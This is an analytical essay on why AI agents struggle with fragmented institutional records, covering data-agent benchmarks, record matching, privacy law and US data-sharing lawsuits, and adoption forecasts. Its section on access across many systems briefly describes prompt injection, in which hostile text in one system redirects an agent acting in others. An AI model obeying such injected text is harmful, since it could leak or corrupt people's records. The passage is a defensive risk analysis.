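- They swapped characters that look alike, such as 5 and S, with a probability of about 10% per character and separately in each table.
- They wrote amounts in many ways, so that $1.5 million might appear as "1.5M", in words, or as "$1,050,000 + $450,000".

If an award number contains six characters that have a look-alike, the chance that all six remain unchanged in both tables is 0.9¹², or about 28%. An agent that joined the tables by exact match would lose most of the contracts, and the database wouldn't report an error.

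The book-review dataset is easier. One question asks for books in English, categorised as "Literature & Fiction", whose ratings average exactly 5.0. The books are in one database and the reviews in another. The researchers deleted the language column and had a model work each book's language into a passage about the book. They also gave the matching identifiers different prefixes ("bid_" and "bref_") and put them in columns with different names. The agent has to notice the mismatch, strip the prefixes and join the tables, then find each book's language in the text, average the ratings and keep only the books that average 5.0. Each of the three agents tested answered the book questions correctly in 14 of 15 attempts.

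They did much worse on the benchmark as a whole. The table gives their single-attempt scores (pass@1).

| Agent | With all information | Without warnings about the damage | Without warnings or table descriptions | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 58% | 55% | $0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 48% | 47% | $0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 50% | 43% | $1.36 |

No agent solved more than 70% of the questions, even with five attempts at each. The marking was also lenient, because it accepted any response that contained the right answer, even if it also contained wrong information.

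GPT-5.5 cost about $1.70 per correct answer, far less than an analyst's time. But its wrong answers cost as much and may look equally plausible, so somebody still has to find them.

### Where the agents went wrong

Of the wrong answers, 57% came from a faulty implementation, 31% from a faulty plan and 11% from choosing the wrong data. In one faulty plan, an agent calculated the average rating for a decade by averaging the books' average ratings, which gives a book with two reviews as much weight as one with 2,000. In one faulty implementation, a search for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE" and mislabelled patients.

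The line between planning failures and implementation failures is uncertain. Ma and colleagues had GPT-5 classify 196 failed attempts, and a human reviewer fully agreed with 20 of 30 classifications. A second model attributed 42% of failures to faulty plans and 44% to implementation. Choosing the wrong data was much less common in both models' classifications, at 11% and 13%. The three agents failed on about 48% of attempts, so using the wrong table or column caused only about 5% of all attempts to fail.

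Some failures look fixable. No agent solved any of the patent questions in the main test, because the agents wrote search patterns to extract the dates and no pattern covered every form the dates took, such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019". The models can read both forms, so having a model read each entry would probably have found many of the missing dates, though it would cost more.

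### Does the mess explain the failures?

Removing the warnings, or both the warnings and the table descriptions, changed accuracy by at most five percentage points. This could mean that agents find the damage themselves, or that they can't repair it even when they know about it.

The small average change also hides large effects in opposite directions. In a dataset of song sales where the same song appears under different spellings, GPT-5.5 got 67% of attempts right with the warnings and 27% without them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 73% with them and 27% without. Each figure comes from only 15 attempts. In the contract data, agents without the warnings explored less and never found the damage. On another question, a warning that didn't apply led an agent to doubt its correct answer and replace it with a wrong one.

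The benchmark has no clean-data control, in which the same agents would answer the same questions using undamaged records, so it can't measure how much of GPT-5.5's 43% failure rate the mess caused. If GPT-5.5 would score 60% on clean data, the mess lowered its score by three points, but if it would score 90%, the mess lowered it by 33. The researchers could add this control, since they worked out the correct answers from the original data.

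*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on deliberately clean records. It simulated a food delivery company in New York, with 81 million orders in an ERP database of 235 tables. Agents had to act on what they found, for instance by banning fraudulent accounts or issuing back pay, and the simulation calculated the consequences. The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8% of the 210 tasks. Models often analysed the wrong quantity or pursued the wrong objective.

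The database had no outdated tables or conflicting figures. The ERP consultants who helped design it called this the biggest difference from their customers' systems. Clean records are therefore not enough to make an agent reliable at demanding analysis. But many of the tasks need forecasts or statistical models, so the 34.8% is a poor guide to how often an agent would correctly update an address.

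### How much better are newer models?

Torres and Mills (2026), in *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension*, report a score of 94.67% on the Data Agent Benchmark, which put them first among 40 entries on its leaderboard. Their system learns which columns play the same role, such as "buyer_id" in one department and "customer_id" in another, and gives the agent only the relevant ones. Without this step, their agent scored 84.13% using Claude Opus 5. An older agent using Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.51%. About three-quarters of the total improvement therefore came from a newer model and better general software around it. (Torres and Mills work for the company behind the system and have not released its code.)

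These scores are for an earlier version of the benchmark, with 54 questions about 12 datasets. The five datasets added since, which all have identifiers damaged row by row, are harder. In Ma and colleagues' results, averaged by dataset, GPT-5.5 scored 63% on the 12 older datasets and 45% on the five newer ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60% and 30%. The leading system might also do considerably worse on the full benchmark. But it must have solved some of the patent questions that every agent failed in the main test, because a system that failed one whole dataset couldn't score above 91.7% (11 out of 12).

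*Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test with 1,514 tasks that mix databases, files, documents and web pages. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored between 59% and 82%, depending on the set of tasks. On one set, with noisy company tables and names in two languages, they scored 71% and 72%.

GPT-5.5 scored 22% on KramaBench, a set of questions about irregular data files. It often answered without opening the files, although it was instructed to calculate from them. In the Data Agent Benchmark, it ran inside OpenAI's own coding software and scored 74% on ten questions adapted partly from KramaBench. The questions weren't identical, but how a company sets up a model seems to matter a great deal.

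Once agents had looked at the data, their most common mistake in this test was selecting the wrong part of it. Ma and colleagues found this mistake fairly rare, perhaps because their agents started with a list of databases. *DSABench* (2026) requires agents to pick the right databases from a catalogue before querying them. Agents did both correctly on at most 14% of tasks, although unclear wording may explain some of the failures. They chose databases better when they could ask what an ambiguous request meant.

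Agents also have trouble with records spread over ordinary business applications. Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) built a fictional company with simulated versions of Salesforce, Zendesk, Slack and other products for *The Era by Eon Benchmark*. Nine models answered 33 questions three times each, and their accuracy ranged from 42.4% to 76.8%. The sample was small, so only three of the 36 differences between pairs of models were statistically reliable.

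While building the test, the researchers found a question that no agent could have answered, however good its model. Answering it required matching recorded calls to customers by an internal number that the call software doesn't show to outside programs. Both systems showed the customer's email address, so the researchers used that instead.

### What about private databases and unwritten rules?

Models may perform better on public databases than on a company's own, because tutorials and textbooks explain many of the public ones. On Spider 2.0-Snow, a well-known test of how well models write database queries, the best score has risen from 23.8% to 96.7%. But an audit that Tomitsuka and colleagues cite found errors in 62.8% of the reference queries released with the test, so a high score may partly reflect agreement with wrong answers.

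*BEAVER* (2024) uses questions from real private data warehouses. In *Beyond the Harness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered only 6.33% to 9.00% of 300 of these questions. That is close to a worst case, because the model had one attempt at each query and couldn't run it to check the result. Sonnet 4.5 is also more than a year old. Tomitsuka and colleagues add that an early release of BEAVER contained duplicate values in columns that should have been unique, which illustrates how anonymising company data can corrupt it. These problems make low scores on private data as hard to interpret as high scores on public data.

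*Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) describes how agents can misread data in DABStep, a benchmark by the payments company Adyen and the AI company Hugging Face. An empty cell in the benchmark's fee table means that the fee applies to every value, not that the value is unknown. An agent that treats empty cells as unknown values gets a plausible but wrong number, with no error message. Agents have a manual to consult, but when the benchmark launched, the best one still got 14.55% of the hard questions right, compared with 76.39% of the easy ones.

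Sourati and colleagues tested one remedy, which is to give agents a description of the data. The models that most often gave up on tasks gained 4.6 percentage points on average, while the strongest models lost 0.4. The strongest models sometimes relied on the description instead of opening the data, and in those cases their accuracy fell from 68% to 31%.

However, GPT-5.5 had written the descriptions from the data alone, so they couldn't include anything that only the staff knew. An explanation from a payments expert might still help. OpenAI's internal data agent, for example, got much faster on one question once it could use saved corrections.

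### Matching records that share no identifier

Entity resolution is harder than removing a prefix because no fixed rule works in every case. Software usually starts by narrowing down the possible matches. Two lists of 100,000 people form 10 billion possible pairs, far too many for a language model to read. A simple program might use surnames and birth dates to find the ten most similar candidates for each person on one list, leaving a million pairs for the model to judge.

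*Entity Matching using Large Language Models*, by Ralph Peeters, Aaron Steiner and Christian Bizer, tested models on pairs of product listings and academic publications. With few or no examples, the best models performed about as well as older ones trained on thousands of labelled pairs. An institution can therefore start matching records without first paying people to label them.

Many errors can still remain. If everyone on the first list has one true match, 900,000 of the million pairs are false. A model that wrongly accepts 0.5% of those creates 4,500 bad links, any of which could attach a death record to a living pensioner. Accepting only near-certain matches reduces the number of bad links but leaves more true matches for staff to find.

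### Can an agent use the screen when there is no API?

With computer use, software sends the model a picture of the screen, the model decides where to click or what to type, and the software does it and sends a new picture. Companies have automated this kind of clicking and typing for years with fixed scripts. If a supplier moves a button, a script may click on empty space, whereas a model can look for the button.

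Models have improved quickly at working with messy, scattered records. *OSWorld* (2024), by Tianbao Xie and colleagues, contains 369 tasks in ordinary office and web software. People completed about 72% of them, while the best model at the time completed 12%. In September 2025, Anthropic reported 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a revised version. Agents still had major shortcomings on *DSAgentBench*, which tests longer data-science work involving notebooks, terminals, browsers and databases on a real computer.

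If an agent took over retyping Pension Credit claims, the old software would still apply its checks, so a form that rejects an impossible date from a caseworker would also reject one from an agent.

But working through the screen is slow. If each case takes two minutes, 10,000 cases take about 333 hours in a single session, although an institution could run several sessions at once. Also, if the connection drops just after the agent presses "submit", the agent can't tell from the frozen screen whether the claim went through, and submitting it again may create a duplicate. A good API can recognise a repeated request, but an agent using the screen has to search for the claim before trying again.

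Computer use doesn't help an agent interpret records, either. Seeing "status: 4" on a screen gives it no more information about what the code means than fetching the same code through an API.

### What if the agent uses the customer's own accounts?

Consumer agents avoid some of the problem because they work for the person whose records they need. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune, and became available in December 2026 to subscribers paying $20 a month.

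An agent can generally get into an account either by using a connection that the user approves on the service's own site, as in British open banking, or by operating a browser in which the user has already logged in. Either way, the login removes the need to match records.

If a patient's agent can download a letter from her hospital and upload it to her insurer, the two institutions also don't need to connect their systems or reach an agreement. People have always carried documents between offices, and the agent does this for them.

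Samantha Jackson's daughter could let an agent search her email for messages from pension funds and fill in the Tell Us Once form. But the agent would have only the daughter's access, so it couldn't open her mother's pension account. It also couldn't read letters that exist only on paper. Once notified, the pension fund would still have to update its own record. If its staff retype notifications by hand, a faster form won't shorten their queue, and might lengthen it by making notifications easier to send.

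### Can AI do the joining-up itself?

An institution could also use AI to connect or replace its old systems, so that later agents have less mess to deal with. The evidence that AI can do this is much stronger for changing code than for combining data.

Schema matching means deciding which field in one system corresponds to which field in another. In *Can Foundation Models Wrangle Your Data?* (2022), Avanika Narayan and colleagues found that GPT-3 was good at detecting errors in data but scored only about 45 out of 100 at matching the fields of medical databases. That score is obsolete. In the more recent Data Agent Benchmark, agents chose the wrong data roughly 5% of the time, but they were answering questions, which requires only a few fields, while merging two systems requires matching all of them.

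Agents can also clean and combine data. Luo and colleagues describe systems that run a cleaning step, check the result and adjust their approach. They place these systems at Level 2 of their scale, where people still design the overall procedure. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as moving towards Level 3.

An institution has to choose how the agent cleans its data. The agent can write a rule, such as "remove everything before the underscore", which staff can read, test on a copy and run again. Or the model can read every record and decide case by case, which copes better with irregular entries but is more expensive and harder to check. A sensible compromise is to use rules for regular records and have the model read the rest. The failures on patent dates suggest that agents don't yet make this choice well by themselves.

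In *ELT-Bench* (2025), Tengjun Jin, Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang had agents build pipelines that collect data from several sources and reshape it for analysis. The best agent spent an average of only $4.30 and took 89 steps per pipeline. Only 3.9% of the resulting data tables were correct, but that agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is several generations old. *DAComp* adds the common task of changing an existing pipeline.

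The strongest field evidence comes from a problem much like the one English hospitals had with the NHS number. Google needed to change identifiers in its advertising software to a longer format before it ran out of numbers. *Migrating Code at Scale with LLMs at Google* (2025), by Celal Ziftci, Stoyan Nikolov and colleagues, describes 39 such migrations that three developers carried out over 12 months. The work took 595 code changes containing 93,574 edits, about 69% of them written by AI. The developers estimated that the whole job took half as long as earlier manual migrations. The estimate comes from a few people using their employer's tool, but it covers real work through to completion. The time saving was smaller than AI's share of the edits, as expected when people still have to review and test the changes.

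Morgan Stanley used AI for an earlier step, turning old code into plain-English descriptions that programmers could use to rewrite it. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that the tool had processed nine million lines that year and saved 280,000 hours. That estimate, nearly two minutes per line, depends heavily on how long the bank assumed its programmers would otherwise have taken. Still, the descriptions could help an institution whose last expert on a system is about to retire.

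Suppliers report more impressive figures. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in 2024 that an AI tool the company sells had cut the average time to upgrade a program to a newer version of Java from 50 developer-days to a few hours. But upgrading a program within one language is easier than translating COBOL and moving its data to a new database.

Code can be translated correctly and still keep the original problem. An exact translation of the Universal Credit software would have cut Danielle Johnson's benefit whenever her employer paid her early, just as the old program did. Programmers can check a translation by giving both versions the same inputs and comparing the results, but the faulty calculation would pass this test.

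Some institutions leave the data where it is and have agents interpret it on request. *LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Systems* (Renney, Nethercott and colleagues, 2026) describes three such pilots, in telecoms security, the care of national heritage sites and customer service for a utility. Each had a prototype within two weeks and a version ready for a pilot within a month, but the models' inconsistent behaviour made it hard to move from prototype to production. Most of the authors work for the consultancy that built the systems, which makes their account of this difficulty more credible than their timetable.

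### Which problems do models solve, and how often do they fail?

Ma and colleagues' results by dataset allow a rough comparison of identifier problems. The table shows the average failure rate for each group, counting all errors, not just failed matches.

| Identifiers in the dataset | Number of datasets | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differ in a consistent way, such as a prefix or abbreviation | 3 | 14% | 17% | 22% |
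| Damaged differently in each row | 6 | 51% | 62% | 53% |
| No mismatched identifiers | 8 | 47% | 50% | 63% |

Agents failed least often on the datasets with consistent mismatches, so these are probably no longer a serious obstacle. The datasets without them were harder for other reasons, such as dates hidden in text or song titles spelt differently. The agents still struggled with damage that varied by row, although those datasets may also have harder questions.

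Current models would do better. On the older 54 questions, the plain agent with Claude Opus 5 failed about 16% of the time and the leading system about 5%. No comparable figure exists for problems with interpreting what the data means, because the failure rate depends on whether someone has documented the meaning. An agent can learn from a manual that an empty cell means "all", but it can't reliably infer a rule that the data doesn't reveal.

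None of these rates applies directly to a particular pension fund or hospital, but an institution can measure its own. It could run an agent on copies of 200 closed cases and compare the results with what staff did. The run would cost less than $200 at GPT-5.5's average in the benchmark, and staff would need time to examine any differences. If the agent made no mistakes in 200 randomly chosen cases, its true failure rate on similar cases would probably be below 1.5%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a mistake.

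## What still blocks an agent that can read every record?

Suppose the council handling Samantha Jackson's death buys a model that perfectly interprets every format, including poor scans, old file types and confusing layouts. The council's agent still couldn't open a tax file without permission, find a fact that nobody wrote down, or stop a pension on its own authority. Giving it access to all the systems it needs would also create a new security risk.

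### How the purpose limits permission

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose main principles Britain kept after leaving the EU, contains a rule called purpose limitation. An organisation must collect personal data only for a specific, explicit and legitimate purpose, and it may not later use the data in a way incompatible with that purpose. To judge compatibility, it considers how closely the old and new purposes are related, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the person, and any safeguards. An incompatible use needs the person's consent or a law that allows it.

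The GDPR covers only living people, so it protects Jackson's husband but not Jackson. If the council has his payslips because the couple claimed Housing Benefit, its agent can use them to work out what he is entitled to now. The council needs a new legal basis for the agent to use the same payslips to choose who gets advertisements for its leisure centre, even though the agent has already read them.

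Agents with memory make this rule harder to enforce. An agent might learn of Mr Jackson's illness while dealing with the death, then use that knowledge a month later in an unrelated fraud check. Because nobody has transferred a file, staff may not notice that the purpose has changed. The council could keep a separate memory for each purpose, but that would bring back some of the fragmentation.

The US Privacy Act of 1974 applies a similar idea to federal agencies. In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia traces the act to public outcry over a 1960s proposal to combine agencies' files in one data centre. An agency generally may not give a person's record to another agency without that person's consent. One exception is a "routine use", which must be compatible with the purpose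 for which the agency collected the record. Before starting a new routine use, the agency must publish a notice describing the records and their users, allow at least 30 days for comments, and inform Congress.

A 1988 amendment to the US Privacy Act added rules for computer matching, in which agencies compare lists of people, for instance to find benefit claimants who earn too much. The agencies need a written agreement first, and the recipient may copy or pass on the records only if the law or the matching itself requires it. Congress also specified that the amendment does not authorise a national data bank or direct links between agencies' computer systems. An agent that can read one agency's wage records and another's benefit records would probably still fall under these rules if it compared them.

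### The American order against information silos

President Donald Trump tried to remove some of these barriers with an executive order dated March 20, 2025, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It requires agency heads to give designated officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records so that they can find waste and fraud. It gave agency heads 30 days to withdraw or change internal guidance that hindered sharing. It also requires "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money, even if an outside company holds it.

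An executive order can't repeal an act of Congress, and this one repeatedly limits its instructions to what is "consistent with law". It could therefore override agencies' own guidance but not the Privacy Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 6749* (2025), a bill to write the order into law, went to a committee in December 2025.

The Department of Agriculture cited the order when it demanded records of everyone who had applied for or received food aid since January 2020, including their names, addresses and Social Security numbers. States run the programme and keep the files, and 21 of them sued, along with the District of Columbia. The department threatened to withhold up to $338 million a quarter from California alone, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *State of California v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2026).

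The court blocked the penalties in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after the department renewed its demand. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. United States Department of Agriculture*, the court made the second decision because the law requires the department and the states to agree on how to protect the data before the states hand it over, and they had not agreed.

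The dispute has since spread to other courts. In August 2026 the California judge declined to block separate federal suits for records from Kentucky, Michigan, Minnesota and Pennsylvania (Mealey's, *States, D.C. Can't Enjoin 4 USDA SNAP Data Suits Despite Issue Overlap*, 2026). In October a Michigan judge paused the suit there until the California court rules (Law360, *Feds' Mich. SNAP Records Fight Paused Pending Calif. Ruling*).

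Another Trump order, on elections, from March 25, 2025, led the Department of Homeland Security to expand SAVE, a system for checking immigration status, so that states could check whole lists of voters against Social Security records. The department launched the new version in May 2025 but published its Privacy Act notice only in October.

In June 2026 Sooknanan ruled that the expansion broke both the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act, and set it aside. In *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused on September 4 to suspend her ruling, partly because the government had raised its main arguments too late. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling three weeks later in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). The majority reasoned that a 1996 immigration law probably overrides the privacy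 laws, because it bars officials from restricting the exchange of citizenship information with the department.

In *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges*, an article for the Democratic-aligned site Democracy Docket, Knutson (2026) reports that three justices dissented and that the plaintiffs will continue their challenge. The Supreme Court's decision lets the system run only during the appeal. An agent that relied on these checks would have lost its legal basis in June and regained it provisionally in September, without any change in the records.

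Other lawsuits concern the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Trump created in 2025. According to the Democracy Defenders Fund's *Big Win for Federal Workers* (2026), a federal judge ruled in October 2026 that the government's personnel office broke the Privacy Act by giving records on tens of millions of current, former and prospective federal workers to DOGE. AFGE (2026), the union that brought the case, also announced the ruling.

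Two more cases were awaiting a final decision when last reported. EPIC's *Challenge to DOGE's Unlawful Seizure of Payment System Data Advances* (2026) says a judge refused in July to dismiss a suit over DOGE's access to Treasury and personnel records. In June a Maryland judge upheld her order for an inquiry into whether DOGE had ignored court limits on its use of Social Security data, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*.

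### Missing facts and conflicting records

Suppose the pension fund lists Mr Jackson at 14 High Street and the housing office lists him at 3 Mill Lane. Neither entry has a date, and no rule makes either office the system of record for addresses. These entries could have come about in at least two ways.

| What happened | Pension fund's entry | Housing office's entry | Where he lives |
|---|---|---|---|
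| He moved to Mill Lane and told only the housing office | 14 High Street | 3 Mill Lane | 3 Mill Lane |
| He moved to High Street and told only the pension fund | 14 High Street | 3 Mill Lane | 14 High Street |

The agent sees the same entries in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which will be wrong in one of them. If the two histories are equally common, it will send half of the letters to the wrong house.

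More evidence can help an agent choose between the two addresses, but reading the same records more carefully doesn't. Suppose a third record always shows one of the two addresses and is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. An agent that followed it would misdirect 300 letters instead of 500. But if a clerk had copied the third record from the pension fund, the agent would still misdirect 500. Dates would often help too, although a recent date might only mean that someone had retyped an old form.

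The council could decide to always use the housing office's address. The agent could then act, but Mr Jackson might not live there.

Sometimes an update is missing. J. Doe 4, a voter in the SAVE case, is a naturalised citizen whose Social Security record doesn't show her citizenship. From that record alone, an agent couldn't tell whether she had never become a citizen or the agency had never updated its files. SAVE's rules require states to contact people whose citizenship it can't confirm. Even so, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that some members of the organisations that sued had lost their voter registrations because SAVE wrongly identified them as non-citizens.

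An agent can also ask people directly. Mr Jackson could confirm his address by text message in a minute, so a missing fact need not cause much delay if somebody knows it and will share it. Getting the fact is harder when the only person who knew it has died, or when the person who knows it has a reason to lie. Some facts also depend on an official's judgement, such as whether two people who share a house count as a couple for a benefit claim.

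### Who may change a record, and who answers for mistakes?

An institution is usually responsible for what its software does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In October 2026 Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, compared AI to giving a child a gun: "you are still responsible for the consequences".

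Responsibility for a mistake is less clear when the council's agent changes the pension fund's records. The council chose the agent, the fund gave it access, a software company supplied the model, and the mistake may have come from the register of deaths. The fund has little reason to allow changes until a contract settles who pays for mistakes.

The law can also require a person to take part in a decision. The GDPR generally prohibits fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person affected explicitly consents. Britain relaxed its version in 2025. Having a clerk approve whatever the agent proposes may not satisfy the GDPR. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's score could itself count as an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. The American matching rules generally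 require an agency to verify a match independently, notify the person and allow time for a reply before cutting a benefit.

If the agent stops the pension of a different Samantha Jackson who is still alive, the fund can restore the old entry, provided its software has kept it. But by then she may have missed a rent payment, and the housing and benefits offices may have copied the false death into their records. If one of them doesn't correct its copy, its next update could send the error back to the fund. The GDPR requires organisations to tell recipients about corrections where possible, so the fund needs a log of who received the data.

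The fund could reduce this risk by having the agent write to each pensioner and wait two weeks before stopping payments. That would protect people who are still alive, but the fund would overpay by two weeks for each pensioner who had died.

Staff may not have time to approve each change. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called constant human review untenable in October 2026 and wants AI tools to do the work "and then report back to us". Will reports that Rojas would give agents "minimal privileges, minimal role", and would let them run without a person only if the agency managed the risks well, had analysed its networks and had a secure buffer zone. These conditions suit agents that look after networks better than agents that decide who gets food aid, because an authorised agent on a well-protected network could still cut off the wrong person.

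Checking a sample of changes is a possible compromise. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 changes a week and 20 of them are wrong. Staff who check 500 at random will find one error a week on average, in a twentieth of the time it would take to check every change. After a few months, they will have a fair estimate of the error rate, but about 19 errors will still get through each week. That may be acceptable if the errors are in telephone numbers. The agency could check every change that is hard to undo, such as stopping a pension.

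### Why access to many systems raises the damage

An agent that can open tax, pension, housing and benefits systems can leak or damage records in all four, while a clerk with a login only for the housing system can do so only there. The combined information is also more useful to a thief, because one file may contain a date of birth and another a bank account number. An agent also works so fast that it could change thousands of records before anybody notices a mistake.

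Agents can also mistake text in a document for instructions, which attackers exploit through prompt injection. A hostile message in one system may therefore affect what an agent does in another. Suppose each of the four systems has a 1% chance per year of delivering such a message. If each system has its own agent, an attack exposes only that system, and the expected number of exposed systems is 0.04 a year. If one agent works across all four, the chance of at least one attack is about 3.9%, but any attack exposes all four systems, so the expected number is about 0.16, or about four times as high. A single agent may be easier to defend than four, which would reduce the difference.

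The council can limit the damage by giving the agent access to only one family's records and ending that access when the case closes. It can also use one agent to read letters from the public and another to change records. But these precautions take work, and they restore some of the barriers that made the records hard to use.

### Is fragmentation also a safeguard?

Fragmented data wastes people's time. Sir David Varney's 2006 review of public services for the British Treasury described a bereaved family that had to contact government 44 times. People who are ill or find forms difficult may miss out on money they are owed.

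Keeping records separate can also protect people. The Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog, argues in *Pitfalls of Trump's Info Silo Executive Order Compromise Privacy* that the order goes against good data security practice and helps the government deport people at the expense of their privacy. In 1989 the US Supreme Court recognised that scattered records have a "practical obscurity" that a computerised summary removes. An agent that can read every record could remove that obscurity without anyone building a central database.

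In 2020 a Dutch court raised a similar concern when it ruled against SyRI, a system that combined several agencies' records to identify people who might commit benefit fraud. The court found that the law authorizing SyRI did not adequately protect people's privacy, partly because the system was opaque.

Fragmentation can also limit how many people a mistake affects. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which began in 2015, compared welfare payments with the tax office's annual income figures. It often spread those figures evenly across the year, as if people had earned the same amount every fortnight, an error much like the one with early paydays in Universal Credit. Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, but the automated scheme reached about 20,000 a week. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

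But fragmentation is a crude safeguard. It keeps a ministry from monitoring Mr Jackson but also keeps a council from helping him, and a determined government can overcome it more easily than he can. It can also preserve errors, because people may never find out which office has the wrong entry. Clear limits on who may use records, and for what purpose, would protect people more precisely, but only if they were enforced.

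### Can an agent get an answer without the record?

The housing office may need to know whether Mr Jackson's income is below a limit, but it doesn't need his payslips. The benefits department could answer yes or no without sharing the record. The EU's digital identity wallet, which member states must offer by the end of 2026, is meant to let people prove they are over 18 without revealing their date of birth.

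SAVE only partly works this way. As the Supreme Court describes it, a state uploads identifying details and receives either confirmation that the person is a citizen or a request for more information. The state learns little, but the Social Security Administration sends Homeland Security sensitive personal data: the person's full name, date of birth, Social Security number and citizenship status.

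Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a record if the agent can ask enough questions. An agent that asks whether an income is above a chosen figure can halve the range with each question and identify one of 1,000 possible values in ten questions. To prevent this, the benefits department would have to set the question in advance or limit how many the agent can ask.

Mistakes are also harder to find when an agent gets only an answer and not the record behind it. An agent told only that J. Doe 4's citizenship is unconfirmed can't see that the record is out of date.

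### Can agents negotiate access themselves?

Agents might reduce the time, now months, that institutions spend agreeing on data access. Grunewald, Gentzen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval*, tested this in a simulated data space, a network whose members keep their own data and attach terms that software can read. Three providers set conditions on the user's location, payment, purpose and type of organisation. An agent compared these with the user's circumstances, chose a provider and requested a contract. Before releasing data, the provider's software checked digitally signed credentials, such as proof of the user's location.

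The agents succeeded in 89% of 600 runs and never broke the providers' terms. Precisely worded requests succeeded 96% to 98% of the time, and casual ones 72%. Many of the failures were unnecessary refusals, partly because the researchers used scripted replies that didn't always answer the agent's questions. Getting the data took a median of 57 seconds when the agent had nothing else to do. The researchers used a small model and public test data, which avoided most of the difficulties of real personal records.

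In a second test, which focused on location rules, a checking agent approved three of 330 requests that should have failed. No data leaked, because the provider's software had already refused them. An institution that lets agents negotiate should therefore enforce its limits outside the model.

A credential can prove that a user is in Germany, but not what the user will do with the data next month. Grunewald and colleagues deliberately left out any control over use after the transfer, which is when a user is most likely to break a purpose limit. Faster negotiation doesn't help when the parties disagree about the terms. The Agriculture Department and the states exchanged letters about a data protection protocol for more than six weeks and ended up back in court.

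## How much delay should a forecast allow for fragmented data?

Getting permission to use records can take longer than connecting them, so a forecaster needs to know which step is delaying a project. Published forecasts disagree about how much delay to expect. Some researchers expect AI to spread slowly because institutions change slowly, however good the models get. Others expect capable agents to fit into existing jobs with little preparation, as a new employee would.

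### What the forecasters predict about integration

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products, people's decisions to use them, and the wider changes in firms, habits and laws that follow. They argue that each step can happen only so fast. Electricity is one of their precedents. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, productivity statistics showed little benefit. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers.

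Narayanan and Kapoor give fragmented data only a small part in this argument and put more weight on knowledge that staff have never written down. Developers therefore have to improve AI products through use in each sector, and for complex work perhaps in each organisation. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in September 2025, in their newsletter also called AI as Normal Technology, that better models won't overcome the barriers to diffusion. They also said that AI usually speeds up steps that earlier technology had already made faster, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the real bottlenecks in place.

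The best-known version of the fast view comes from Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher. In *Situational Awareness*, he predicted a "drop-in remote worker" by about 2027, an agent that joins a company like a new hire and uses its ordinary software. He expected companies to need a lot of tedious work to get value from weaker models. But he thought the drop-in worker might arrive before they finished and make much of that work unnecessary, in which case AI's economic value would jump.

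The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. The paper, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, contrasts two ways AI can enter a hospital. To install an older sepsis predictor, the medical director held long meetings, paid millions of dollars, hired IT experts to connect it and sent doctors for training. With a chatbot, a doctor just types in a treatment plan and asks whether anything is missing. The group calls this kind of general AI "near-trivial to integrate into various workflows".

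Scott Alexander, one of the group's writers, has since estimated the delay in *My AI Opinions* (2026). He defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge work jobs and when it actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. He bases the ten-year figure on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread to most jobs, and shortens that time because AI has started faster. The gap could be shorter because a company could sign a contract one day and have the AI start connecting itself to the company's systems the next. Regulation accounts for almost all the probability he gives to a gap of more than ten years.

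Both sides therefore expect regulation to slow AI down. They disagree about whether a good enough model can do the rest of the work of integrating itself into an organisation. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, repeatedly improving its own design.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces the disagreement between AI 2027 and Narayanan and Kapoor to where they think AI progress happens. In AI 2027, it happens mostly inside a laboratory, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think it depends on feedback from real use. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, fragmented data could slow the improvement of agents as well as their deployment, because developers learn little from cases their agents can't reach.

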